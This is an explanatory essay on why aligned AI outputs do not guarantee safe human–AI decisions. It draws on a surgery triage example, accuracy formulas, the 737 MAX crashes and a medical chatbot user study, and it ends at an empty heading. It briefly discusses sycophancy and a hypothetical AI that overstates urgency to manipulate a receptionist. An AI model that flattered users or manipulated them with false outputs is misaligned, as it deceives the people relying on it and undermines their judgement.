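# The safety of joint human–AI decisions when the AI's outputs are aligned

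## What output alignment, joint decisions and safety mean

A joint human–AI decision is one shaped by both an AI system's output and a person's judgement, whoever has the final say. A radiologist who reads a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis makes a joint decision, as does someone with a sore knee who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, has mostly dealt with the AI's part in such decisions. The result also depends on what the person asked for, how they read the answer, and when they overruled it. Researchers disagree about how far good outputs from the AI make the resulting decisions safe, and much of the disagreement arises because they use "aligned" and "safe" to mean different things.

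Suppose patients send messages to a doctor's surgery overnight. Each morning a receptionist decides which patients need a call from a doctor that day, and an AI system helps her.

### Three meanings of "aligned"

People might call the surgery's AI aligned because it is trying to do what the surgery wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this meaning in 2018. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, he called it intent alignment: "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". The definition covers motive but not knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant who believes that the employer likes apples and goes to buy some is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. By the same reasoning, an AI that honestly mistakes "tight chest since the gym" for a pulled muscle and marks the message as routine can still be intent-aligned.

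Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, since it is unclear what counts as a trained model's motive. Its narrowness is still useful, because an AI that works against its users needs a different remedy from one that is merely wrong. But in joint decisions, an AI can also lead a person to err, for example with a sincere and persuasive argument that is false. The definition treats some of these failures as matters of "competence", which can make them seem minor.

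Another reason to call the AI aligned is that its outputs are correct, as when the messages it marks as urgent are urgent. But an output can be accurate about a poorly chosen target, so a correct forecast of a patient's costs can still mislead a doctor about the patient's needs. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, describes a health-care model that used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because of structural inequalities in the US, Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly worried about bias.

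Output alignment can also mean only that the AI agrees with its user. If the receptionist thinks that a certain patient always exaggerates, an AI that puts his message at the bottom of the list is aligned with her in this sense. Developers' methods can drift towards this kind of agreement, though it seems too weak to call alignment. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), existing efforts to align AI rely heavily on human preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, and those preferences may be misinformed or harmful. An AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Agreement also affects how people judge a system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person may put high trust in a system that aligns with them without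 having assessed its advice.

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes how two meanings of "alignment" became confused. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, could do many tasks but did not follow instructions, and alignment techniques turned it into a product that did. AI researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting models to do what we want, whereas it had previously meant getting them to *want* to do what we want. The essay itself uses the more careful term "intent alignment" for an AI that behaves as intended. This describes behaviour, so it differs from Christiano's meaning.

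Output alignment means that an AI's answers and recommendations, judged one by one, fit what the relevant people intend. It is the part of alignment that a tester can inspect directly, because it requires no view about the AI's motives. The definition alone doesn't settle whether "fit" means true or pleasing. If the surgery wants messages sorted by medical need, the output-aligned AI is the one that sorts them accurately, but an agreeable AI will pass if the surgery scores it by how rarely the receptionist complains.

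Intentions are only one possible target for alignment. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) also considers instructions, preferences, interests and values, and each target has a weakness. Instructions are what I tell the AI to do, but it can take them too literally. Intentions are what I mean by those instructions, but they may rest on bad information. Preferences are what my behaviour reveals, or what I would want if I were rational and informed, but people prefer things that hurt them. Interests are what is objectively good for me, but wronging you may serve them. Values are what the AI morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it, but people disagree about them.

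Whichever target the surgery picks, it has to pick it in advance. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) warns against inferring misalignment from bad results. If nobody fixed the intention beforehand, almost any harm can later be called "unintended", and "misaligned" comes to mean whatever went wrong. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one can run for a day without harming anyone. Whether the AI was aligned on Monday therefore depends on what the surgery had asked of it by then, and the safety of Monday's decisions has to be assessed separately.

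### What safety covers, and for whom

System-level safety means that the whole process of people, AI and procedures prevents unacceptable harm. The idea comes from systems safety, an engineering discipline that developed in the twentieth century as technical systems and the organisations around them became more complex. In systems safety, a loss is an outcome that people have defined as undesirable. At the surgery, one example is a patient with a heart attack waiting until Thursday for a call. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as an urgent message sitting in the routine pile at noon when nobody plans to open that pile again. Engineers work on hazards so that they can act before a loss occurs. They can redesign the process so that the hazardous state cannot arise, or add a control that brings the process back to normal, such as a second check of the routine pile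 before lunch.

Kroll and colleagues describe safety as an emergent property, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and is hard to express in terms of any one part. Benchmark results for accuracy, robustness or alignment describe a component. Kroll and colleagues consider such results necessary for responsible design but not enough on their own to establish safety, since accidents can happen when no component has failed.

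STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is one way to look for such accidents before they happen. The analyst models who and what controls the process. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) includes users and teams, AI components and organisational processes in that model. The analyst then asks how harm could occur while everything works as designed, for example because someone misunderstands how another part works. Suppose the receptionist assumes the AI looks at the photographs patients attach, but it reads only the text. Without anything failing, a patient who writes only "see photo" would be left waiting, even though the picture plainly shows the rash.

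The receptionist is the AI's user, but she is not the one who falls ill. Alignment research has tended to aim at the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes, and a surgery that took this approach literally would leave its patients out. System-level safety has to include everyone the decision affects, such as the patient whose message went into the wrong pile, the patient who lost a same-day call to a false alarm, and any group whose messages the system routinely ranks low, perhaps because they write in a second language. Kroll and colleagues likewise count both harms to individuals, who can lose jobs, freedom or social services, and harms to groups, such as surveillance or demeaning representation. It matters a great deal who writes the list of losses, because nobody will design a control against a harm that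 is not on it.

### How a person and an AI share a decision

In the simplest arrangement, the AI gives advice and a person then decides. The AI marks each message "today" or "can wait", and the receptionist makes the choice. She may see the mark with the message, or she may have to record her own view first. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviewed 105 empirical studies published between 2013 and mid-2023 and found 131 distinct sequences of interaction. The advice came with the problem in 67 of them and after the person's first judgement in 28, and in 25 the person had to ask for help. These categories overlap somewhat.

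Researchers can tell whether the advice changed the receptionist's mind only if she commits to an answer before seeing it. But *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) notes that many real decisions have no such first step. People who have written down a guess may also anchor on it.

Human review of an AI's choice looks similar to AI advice on the screen, but doing nothing has a different effect. In review, the AI sorts the messages into two piles, and the sorting stands unless the receptionist moves something. If she is distracted all morning, every one of the AI's choices takes effect, whereas with advice no message gets an answer until she decides. The phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between the two arrangements, since Schoeffer and colleagues define it as a human decision-maker who keeps the power to override the AI's initial recommendation.

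An AI can also filter what a person sees. The receptionist gets the thirty messages the AI picks out, and the rest go to a folder for later in the week. She has full authority over those thirty, but however good her judgement is, she has no practical influence on the rest. The 2025 review doesn't list filtering as a separate pattern among its seven, even though anyone who uses a spam filter or a ranked search page shares decisions this way every day.

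Under delegation with a veto, the AI books the calls itself and the receptionist can cancel or add one within the hour. Delegation of any kind appeared in only nine of the review's sequences, under widely varying conditions. In some studies, people handed a decision over blind and could not supervise it afterwards. In one, the AI decided who should handle the case, and the person could object and take charge. Deferral is a rule by which the AI decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person.

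In any of these arrangements, formal authority over a decision is a poor guide to who influences it. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), a literature review, found that in the most common role for AI, users keep the final say, and that these users were nearly always health-care staff. It adds that the AI's help can still shape the decision through cognitive biases and too much or too little reliance on the AI.

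### Following, overriding and the accuracy of the pair

In this literature, reliance means the behaviour of following or overriding an AI's recommendation. Trust is an attitude, and it can differ from behaviour. For example, a receptionist with ten minutes to handle forty messages may follow an AI that she does not trust. Overreliance is following incorrect advice from the AI, and underreliance is rejecting or discounting correct advice.

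Studies count these errors in different ways, so their figures are often not comparable. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used what they call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Under this view, the receptionist over-relies if the AI labels an urgent message "can wait" and she leaves it. Ten others used a stricter count that also includes her first judgement, and the remaining two examined how far the technology dominates the person. Under the strict count, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets it out, she over-relies only if she was right at first and the AI changed her mind. If she and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can infer reliance, because she might have made the same mistake alone. Schoeffer and colleagues also use overreliance and underreliance to mean simply too few or too many overrides.

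Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence, or to miss problems that the automation did not flag. The receptionist shows it when she reads "pain down my left arm", sees "can wait" beside it, and moves on. She also shows it when she could open the unflagged messages but never does. It is one of several causes of overreliance, along with haste and ignorance of the subject.

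To see what all this does to the quality of decisions, let *a* be the AI's own accuracy. The retention rate is the share of the AI's right answers on which the person's final decision is also right. The correction rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the final decision is nevertheless right. Then

joint accuracy = *a* × retention rate + (1 − *a*) × correction rate.

The formula restates one that Schoeffer and colleagues give for yes-or-no decisions. In theirs, final accuracy is the share of all cases in which the person follows a correct recommendation, plus the share in which the person overrides a wrong one. With only two options, the overreliance rate, as traditionally counted, is one minus the correction rate, and the underreliance rate is one minus the retention rate.

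Suppose the surgery gets 1,000 messages in a month and the AI is right on 800 of them. The receptionist keeps 95% of the AI's right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones.

| | She follows the AI | She overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (800) | 760 right decisions | 40 wrong decisions (underreliance) |
| AI wrong (200) | 120 wrong decisions (overreliance) | 80 right decisions |

Joint accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84. She corrects 80 of the AI's wrong decisions and overturns 40 of its right ones, so the pair beats the AI by four percentage points. Because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, each percentage point of retention she loses cancels four points of correction. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, each point of retention lost cancels nineteen points of correction.

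How often a person follows the AI is, by itself, a poor measure of how accurate their joint decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow two-thirds of its recommendations. If they override exactly the wrong recommendations, joint accuracy is 100%. If they override only correct ones, it falls to 33.3%.

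Complementarity is the case in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. If the receptionist would have got 86% right by herself, the surgery's 84% doesn't qualify, because the pair does better than the AI but worse than she would alone. Schoeffer and colleagues would still call it complementarity, since their main definition requires only that the human improve on the AI. They mention the stricter version in a footnote. Readers who see "complementarity" reported therefore need to check which baseline was used.

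The formula's two rates are not fixed traits of a person and may shift as the AI gets better or worse. The formula also gives every error the same weight. Joint accuracy would be 84% whether the receptionist's 160 remaining mistakes were all unnecessary calls, which waste a doctor's time, or included a dozen messages about heart attacks left until Thursday. To assess safety, a surgery would have to work out the correction rate for urgent messages separately.

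## Why aligned outputs do not guarantee a safe joint decision

Suppose the surgery's AI marked every message correctly. In the formula for joint accuracy, *a* would be 1 and the correction rate would drop out, so joint accuracy would equal the retention rate. If the receptionist still kept only 95% of the AI's right answers, she would get one decision in twenty wrong, and some of those could involve heart attacks.

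Output alignment and intent alignment are properties of the AI, but harm comes from what people then do, or fail to do, in a particular setting. How a person responds to an output depends on many things the output doesn't determine, such as how tired she is and what she thinks the AI has looked at. So inferring that a decision will be safe requires a premise about the person and the setting, as well as aligned outputs.

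Aligned outputs do not guarantee a safe joint decision, but better outputs usually help. For example, if the surgery's AI went from 80% to 90% accuracy while the receptionist's two rates stayed the same, joint accuracy would rise from 84% to 89.5%.

### A bowl in the microwave

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) express the argument mathematically, using ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and other self-steering systems. Developers mostly try to make generative AI safe through output alignment, which means tuning its outputs to agree with examples and feedback from people. Bajcsy and Fisac object that an output's consequences depend on how users respond over time.

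In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. The child picks a metal one and puts it in the microwave. "Take a bowl" is not false, and it helps the child do what they want. Someone rating that sentence alone would probably approve it. The safer answer tells the child to take a microwave-safe bowl, but only someone thinking about the child's next move would see the need to specify that.

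The same problem arises in driving. A car that speeds up towards a traffic jam hasn't hit anything yet, but it may soon be unable to stop in time. Control engineers therefore check whether each action leaves at least one safe way to continue.

Bajcsy and Fisac model the interaction with three states that change together. In simplified notation:

| State | In the kitchen | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
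| World, *s* | Which bowl is in the microwave | The chatbot's output and the child's action |
| Person, *h* | What the child believes and intends | The output, the child's action, and what the child observes |
| AI, *m* | The chatbot's internal record of the conversation | The output, the child's action, and what the AI observes |

They then separate people's values from their critical needs. Values are an objective for the AI to pursue as well as it can, and it may trade one off against another. Needs are constraints that it must meet at every moment. A failure is any combination of *s* and *h* that violates a critical need, for example because the person is injured or financially ruined. The interaction is safe if it never enters the set of failures, *F*:

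(*s*, *h*) is outside *F* at every time *t*.

The AI's output isn't part of this condition and matters only through the states it leads to, so a test that grades outputs one at a time doesn't measure whether the condition is met. Average scores are a poor substitute too, because good outcomes in most cases don't make up for serious harm in one.

The AI can't check the condition directly, since it doesn't see all of *s* or *h*. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may not notice that a remark has hurt somebody. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore substitute a condition on the AI's own state *m*, which must never enter the set of states in which the AI assesses that a failure may have happened. They call a starting state safe if at least one AI policy (a rule for choosing outputs) keeps *m* out of that set forever, for every human response the designers allow for.

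To find the safe states, they treat the interaction as a game between the AI and an imaginary opponent who chooses the worst of the allowed human responses. Let the safety margin be the distance from failure. Each starting state then has a value:

*V* is the smallest safety margin that ever occurs if the AI plays as well as possible and the person responds as badly as the designers allow.

If *V* is negative, no AI policy can rule out failure, however good the AI's intentions are.

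A safety guarantee depends on which human responses the designers allow for. They could allow for anything a person might physically do, or exclude knowingly dangerous actions. The guarantee won't cover what real people do if the designers exclude too many responses, but the AI becomes too cautious to be useful if they exclude too few. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that anyone who wanted only to avoid failures could leave the AI switched off. They propose a safety filter that overrides an output only when no safe future would otherwise remain.

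### Safety belongs to the whole

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the STPA method, similarly argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Reliable parts can still make a dangerous system, as with the surgery's unread photographs, and a system with an unreliable part can be safe if something else contains the failures. Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of controlling the whole system. Output alignment resembles reliability because it concerns whether one part does what people intended, so it does not guarantee that the joint decision is safe.

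Großmann makes the point about AI in particular, claiming that alignment "does not compose". Here an aligned system is one that satisfies some agreed specification. If a model's alignment is supposed to justify releasing it, the guarantee must still hold when the model interacts with people, institutions and other AI systems. If we need to check the group separately, the guarantee didn't carry over from its members, and we have to establish it again at each level.

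In one of Großmann's examples, a small group of hackers encounters an unfamiliar kind of software and would normally give up. An AI explains how the software is built, interprets some logs and helps adapt existing code. Each answer is permissible on its own, but together they can make the break-in feasible. The harmful plan belongs to the hackers, so checking each output separately may reveal nothing wrong.

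The experiments that Großmann cites mostly involve teams of AI agents, and he concedes that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. For a person working with one AI, the claim is supported by reasoning and examples. These are enough to refute a guarantee, which takes only one sound counterexample, but they don't show how often aligned outputs lead to harm.

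A related argument, in *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), starts from the premise that alignment will never be complete. The paper is about robots that keep learning after their release, and it uses "alignment" to mean a match between a robot's behaviour and society's values. It argues that a closer match doesn't always make behaviour more acceptable, because even a closely aligned robot may learn to do something that people can't accept. It compares the task to building a playground, where children will fall whatever the builders do, so the builders limit the height of the climbing frame and put something soft underneath. Making AI safe likewise requires some work on its surroundings.

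### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they pushed its nose up when its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

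*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, explains how the MCAS software worked. MCAS moved the stabilizer when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

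MCAS took its reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors. On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat worked out what was happening. On that pilot's advice, the crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor and landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had used the cutout switches.

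The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few, which they didn't fully correct. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

The two flights are close to a natural experiment. Both had the same sensor fault and the same software, but the people in the cockpit responded differently, and one aircraft landed and the other crashed.

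The pilots of the second flight were also missing information. The House committee's majority staff found that Boeing had chosen not to tell the vast majority of MAX pilots that MCAS existed. Boeing also had references to it removed from documents for airlines. After the crash, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false reading and included an instruction to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there.

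That was not enough to save Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Flight data suggest that the crew set the switches to cutout, but the nose was still heavy and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The data also suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. MCAS moved the stabilizer once more, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

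Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classed the hazard as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately and need no exceptional skill. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer without feeding in a false sensor reading, so its test pilots did not face the shaking control column and the speed and altitude warnings that a bad sensor would also set off. The NTSB found that on all three flights the pilots' responses differed from one another and did not match Boeing's assumptions.

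Boeing had evidence that its assumptions could fail. The House committee discovered that in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, compared with about four seconds for a typical reaction, and found the result "catastrophic". The finding appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the committee saw no sign that Boeing had told the FAA. In Bajcsy and Fisac's terms, Boeing had excluded a human response that it had already seen in its own simulator.

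World of Aviation's *Indonesia releases final report on Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crash* (2019) reproduces the nine contributing factors listed in Indonesia's final report. They include the reliance on one sensor, a repair that left that sensor miscalibrated, a warning light that Boeing hadn't enabled correctly, the missing log entries, and the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. In Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, an Indonesian investigator says the crash would not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent. Leveson's theory describes this kind of accident.

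### Was MCAS an aligned system?

Some people in AI safety cite MCAS as proof that aligned systems have already killed people. They argue that the software did what its designers wanted, given the sensor data, and that it was trying to keep the aircraft safe but had the wrong information, as an intent-aligned AI might.

One difficulty with this example is that MCAS was not an AI. It applied a fixed rule and wasn't trying to do anything, so it could be called intent-aligned only figuratively. Defenders of the example reply that a neural network could have done the same job. That may be true, but the example then depends on a hypothetical system instead of the one that was actually used.

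A more serious problem is that the investigators faulted the design itself. Indonesia's report lists reliance on a single sensor as a weakness of MCAS. The House committee's staff concluded that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. The chief project engineer told them that when he approved MCAS, he didn't know it used only one sensor or could activate repeatedly. So although MCAS followed its programmed rule, it may not have done what Boeing wanted. World of Aviation reports that after the crashes, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, activate only once in response to a false reading, and always let the pilots override it with the control column.

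MCAS's outputs were not aligned, since nobody at Boeing or in the cockpit wanted the nose pushed down on the flights that crashed. The case is therefore weak evidence that aligned systems kill people. It is much better evidence that a company can certify an automatic system as safe based on a false assumption about how people will respond.

### Would a fully aligned AI foresee the response?

A defender of alignment can say that the chatbot in the kitchen wasn't really aligned. An AI that cared about what the child wanted would care about not starting a fire, so it would consider which bowl the child might pick up and warn the child about metal. The child's response is a fact about the world, and a good assistant takes relevant facts into account.

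I think this is the best objection to the insufficiency argument, and Bajcsy and Fisac accept part of it, since they want AI systems to reason about how people will respond. They showed GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a conversation in which an AI told a child home alone to microwave popcorn in a bowl covered with a plate. When they asked whether the child might have been harmed, GPT-4 pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up under the plate. They call this evidence anecdotal, but later models are far more capable, and we should expect them to get warnings of this kind right.

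However, the AI's foresight is limited by what it can know about its user. In Bajcsy and Fisac's model, the AI generally doesn't know the person's internal state or how they make decisions, so it has to estimate both from what they type, click or buy. Some needs are common sense, such as avoiding electrocution, but greater intelligence won't reveal a user's severe allergy if nobody has mentioned it. The AI can ask questions, but it can't ask about everything, and people don't always know which facts matter.

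Even an AI with perfect intentions can also contribute to harm when relevant facts are unknown. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which is harmless by all current knowledge. Unknown to anyone, a pathogen relies on a closely related interaction, so the same work could help someone do harm.

An AI could deal with this uncertainty by preparing for every response it can imagine. It could warn the child about metal, steam, hot handles and overcooking, but the child might stop reading. It could also choose its words for their effect. Suppose the surgery's AI predicts that the receptionist will ignore an ordinary "today" mark on a message from the patient she thinks exaggerates. It could overstate the urgency so that she calls the patient. The patient might be better off that morning, but the output would be false, and the AI would be manipulating the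 receptionist. Bajcsy and Fisac themselves warn that someone could misuse better models of how people respond in order to exploit users.

If *V* is negative, the AI may understand that things could go wrong and still have no output that prevents it, because it can't make people follow its advice even when the advice is right.

The objection is right that a well-meaning AI that also knows enough about its users will avoid many of the harms that one without that knowledge would cause. But Christiano's definition of intent alignment does not require this knowledge. Anyone who relies on the objection therefore has to show, for a particular AI and particular users, that the AI knows enough and that the users will act on what it tells them.

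### Defining alignment by its consequences

If an aligned AI is defined as one that people won't regret having used, then alignment guarantees safety, but only because an AI that leads people into disaster would not count as aligned.

Calling an AI misaligned because its outputs led to harm is the inference from bad results that Großmann warns against. It makes the claim that aligned outputs guarantee safety untestable, because no system that caused harm could count as aligned. There is also no natural point at which to judge whether a system was aligned. Suppose that in 2000 an AI had invented the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. People at the time could reasonably have called it aligned. If transformers did severe damage decades later, a definition based on outcomes would make the AI misaligned all along. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging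 an action on what people could have known when they took it.

This argument works well against definitions based on actual outcomes, but less well against one based on expected outcomes. We could call an AI aligned if, given what anyone could know in advance, harm is unlikely once people have responded to its outputs. The surgery could test whether its AI meets this definition by running it for a month with its own receptionists and counting the urgent messages that nobody answered in time.

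But that month would test the AI, the receptionists and the Monday rush together. With a new receptionist, or half the staff off sick, the same AI might fail. Defining alignment by expected consequences makes it nearly the same as system-level safety. I don't object to people using the word that way, as long as they don't then call a model aligned based on its outputs in a laboratory.

Others say that alignment was only meant to prevent catastrophes, such as AI systems taking control from humans, and that preventing kitchen fires is outside its purpose. Großmann answers that this assumes we can identify the catastrophic risks in advance, whereas in a complex society small changes can build on each other and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw. That warning is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. An AI that isn't trying to take control is much less dangerous than one that is,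 and intent alignment may provide most of the protection against that danger, though it does much less to protect the surgery's patients.

### How better alignment can encourage riskier deployment

People decide where to use an AI partly by how well it seems to behave, although the argument so far has treated the setting as fixed. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". Alignment here is a matter of degree, roughly how far the system does what people want. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do anything useful. As alignment improves, the system starts to do many useful things, though imperfectly and in ways that nobody fully understands. The incentive to deploy it is then huge, even though it still isn't trustworthy.

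Improving the AI could leave the surgery's patients worse off for a time. Suppose the surgery gets 100 urgent messages a month. An early AI misses 20 of them, so the surgery has the receptionist reread everything, and she catches 18 of the 20. Two patients wait too long. A better AI misses only five, but the surgery decides that rereading is no longer worth the time, so five patients wait too long. If a later version misses only one, patients are better off than they were with the early AI and the rereading.

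Krueger expects speed to add to the pressure to remove the person from the decision. An organisation may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do, while an AI system could act on them in milliseconds. As AI gets faster, waiting for human judgement becomes a greater disadvantage, and the delay gets harder to justify as the AI looks more reliable.

The argument depends on who bears the consequences of failure. Krueger is mainly concerned with human extinction. A company could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and most of that risk would fall on other people. A surgery that has to answer for a missed heart attack has a stronger reason to keep its second check. Krueger offers no data on how often better alignment has led people to drop such checks, and a careful organisation could keep them when its AI improves and benefit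 from the lower risk. To do that, it would have to measure how many errors get past the AI and the receptionist together, because judging by the AI's error rate alone, the surgery would have thought everything was improving.

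## What is lost between the person and the AI

An AI can answer only the question someone asks, and the person then acts on their understanding of the answer. Suppose a woman with a terrible headache asks a chatbot which painkiller to take. She leaves out that the pain came on within seconds, because she doesn't know this can mean bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot suggests paracetamol. Or she mentions it and the chatbot lists migraine, a tension headache and a bleed as possible causes, but she decides it must be migraine. In both conversations, the AI may be trying to help her, and everything it writes may be true.

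Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much information is lost in each direction between the person and the AI. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios, and asked them to respond as if the events were happening at home. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The scenarios also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

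Participants chose one of five courses of action, ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors who wrote the scenarios had agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case, and a participant's answer counted as right if it included at least one.

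Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, each of which supplied 600 responses. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before replying. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service.

### Where the right answers went

The experiment didn't examine the three models' motives, but nothing suggests that they were working against their users. They were also accurate about the conditions when given the whole scenario as text. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition remained after each stage.

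| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names one when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models' average accuracy fell from 94.9% to about 69% when they had to rely on what users told them. The users' final answers were at least another 34 percentage points less accurate, so more accuracy was lost after the AI had mentioned a right answer than before. If we count the AI as right whenever it mentioned a relevant condition, the retention rate was at most about 50%. It was lower if any users thought of a relevant condition that the AI had missed.

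The control group, who did not use the chatbots, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. They were also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that a doctor would want to rule out.

Users typically had to choose from a short list of conditions after a conversation. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34% were right. Users included 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. Part of the drop in the table comes from the scoring, because an answer needed only one match and shortening the list risked removing it. A user who knew which suggestion to keep would have lost nothing by shortening the list, but knowing that required the medical knowledge the user had gone to the chatbot for.

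Choosing the right course of action matters more for safety than naming the illness, and the models were much less accurate at it even without users involved. Given the whole scenario, GPT-4o chose correctly 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%, an average of 56.3%. Chatbot users chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was statistically indistinguishable from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Even if the conversations had conveyed the models' advice perfectly, people who followed it would have made the wrong choice more than four times in ten. The experiment is strong evidence that the models' accurate knowledge of conditions failed to reach users, but weaker evidence about what happens when an AI is reliably right about what to do.

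The GPT-4o group was nevertheless more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Inside the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A user with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. One user seems to have held back information on purpose, to test whether the model's suggestions would fit what they hadn't mentioned.

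The models also made mistakes. One focused on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia that had little to do with the case. Another told a user to call an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In two cases, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. Some users coped with such errors, including one with kidney-stone pain who redirected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms.

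Two people given the haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but information was also lost, because the second person left out the sudden onset, a classic sign of a haemorrhage. The omission doesn't excuse the reply. A stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so the second message already called for urgent care, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

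Thirty conversations are enough to show what kinds of thing go wrong but too few to say how often each one does.

### Exams and simulated patients missed the problem

The usual tests of these models would not have predicted this failure. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a medical licensing exam dataset, on the same conditions as the scenarios. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so a developer could not have used them to predict which scenarios would cause trouble.

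Simulated patients were not much better as a guide to how real people would do. When GPT-4o played the patient and consulted the same three models, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the real participants. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose wrongly. Their scores for naming conditions had no relationship to those of real people.

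In *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering test questions with an AI's help, the simulated users also could not reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. They came closer after the researchers trained them on real conversations.

### Would newer models do better?

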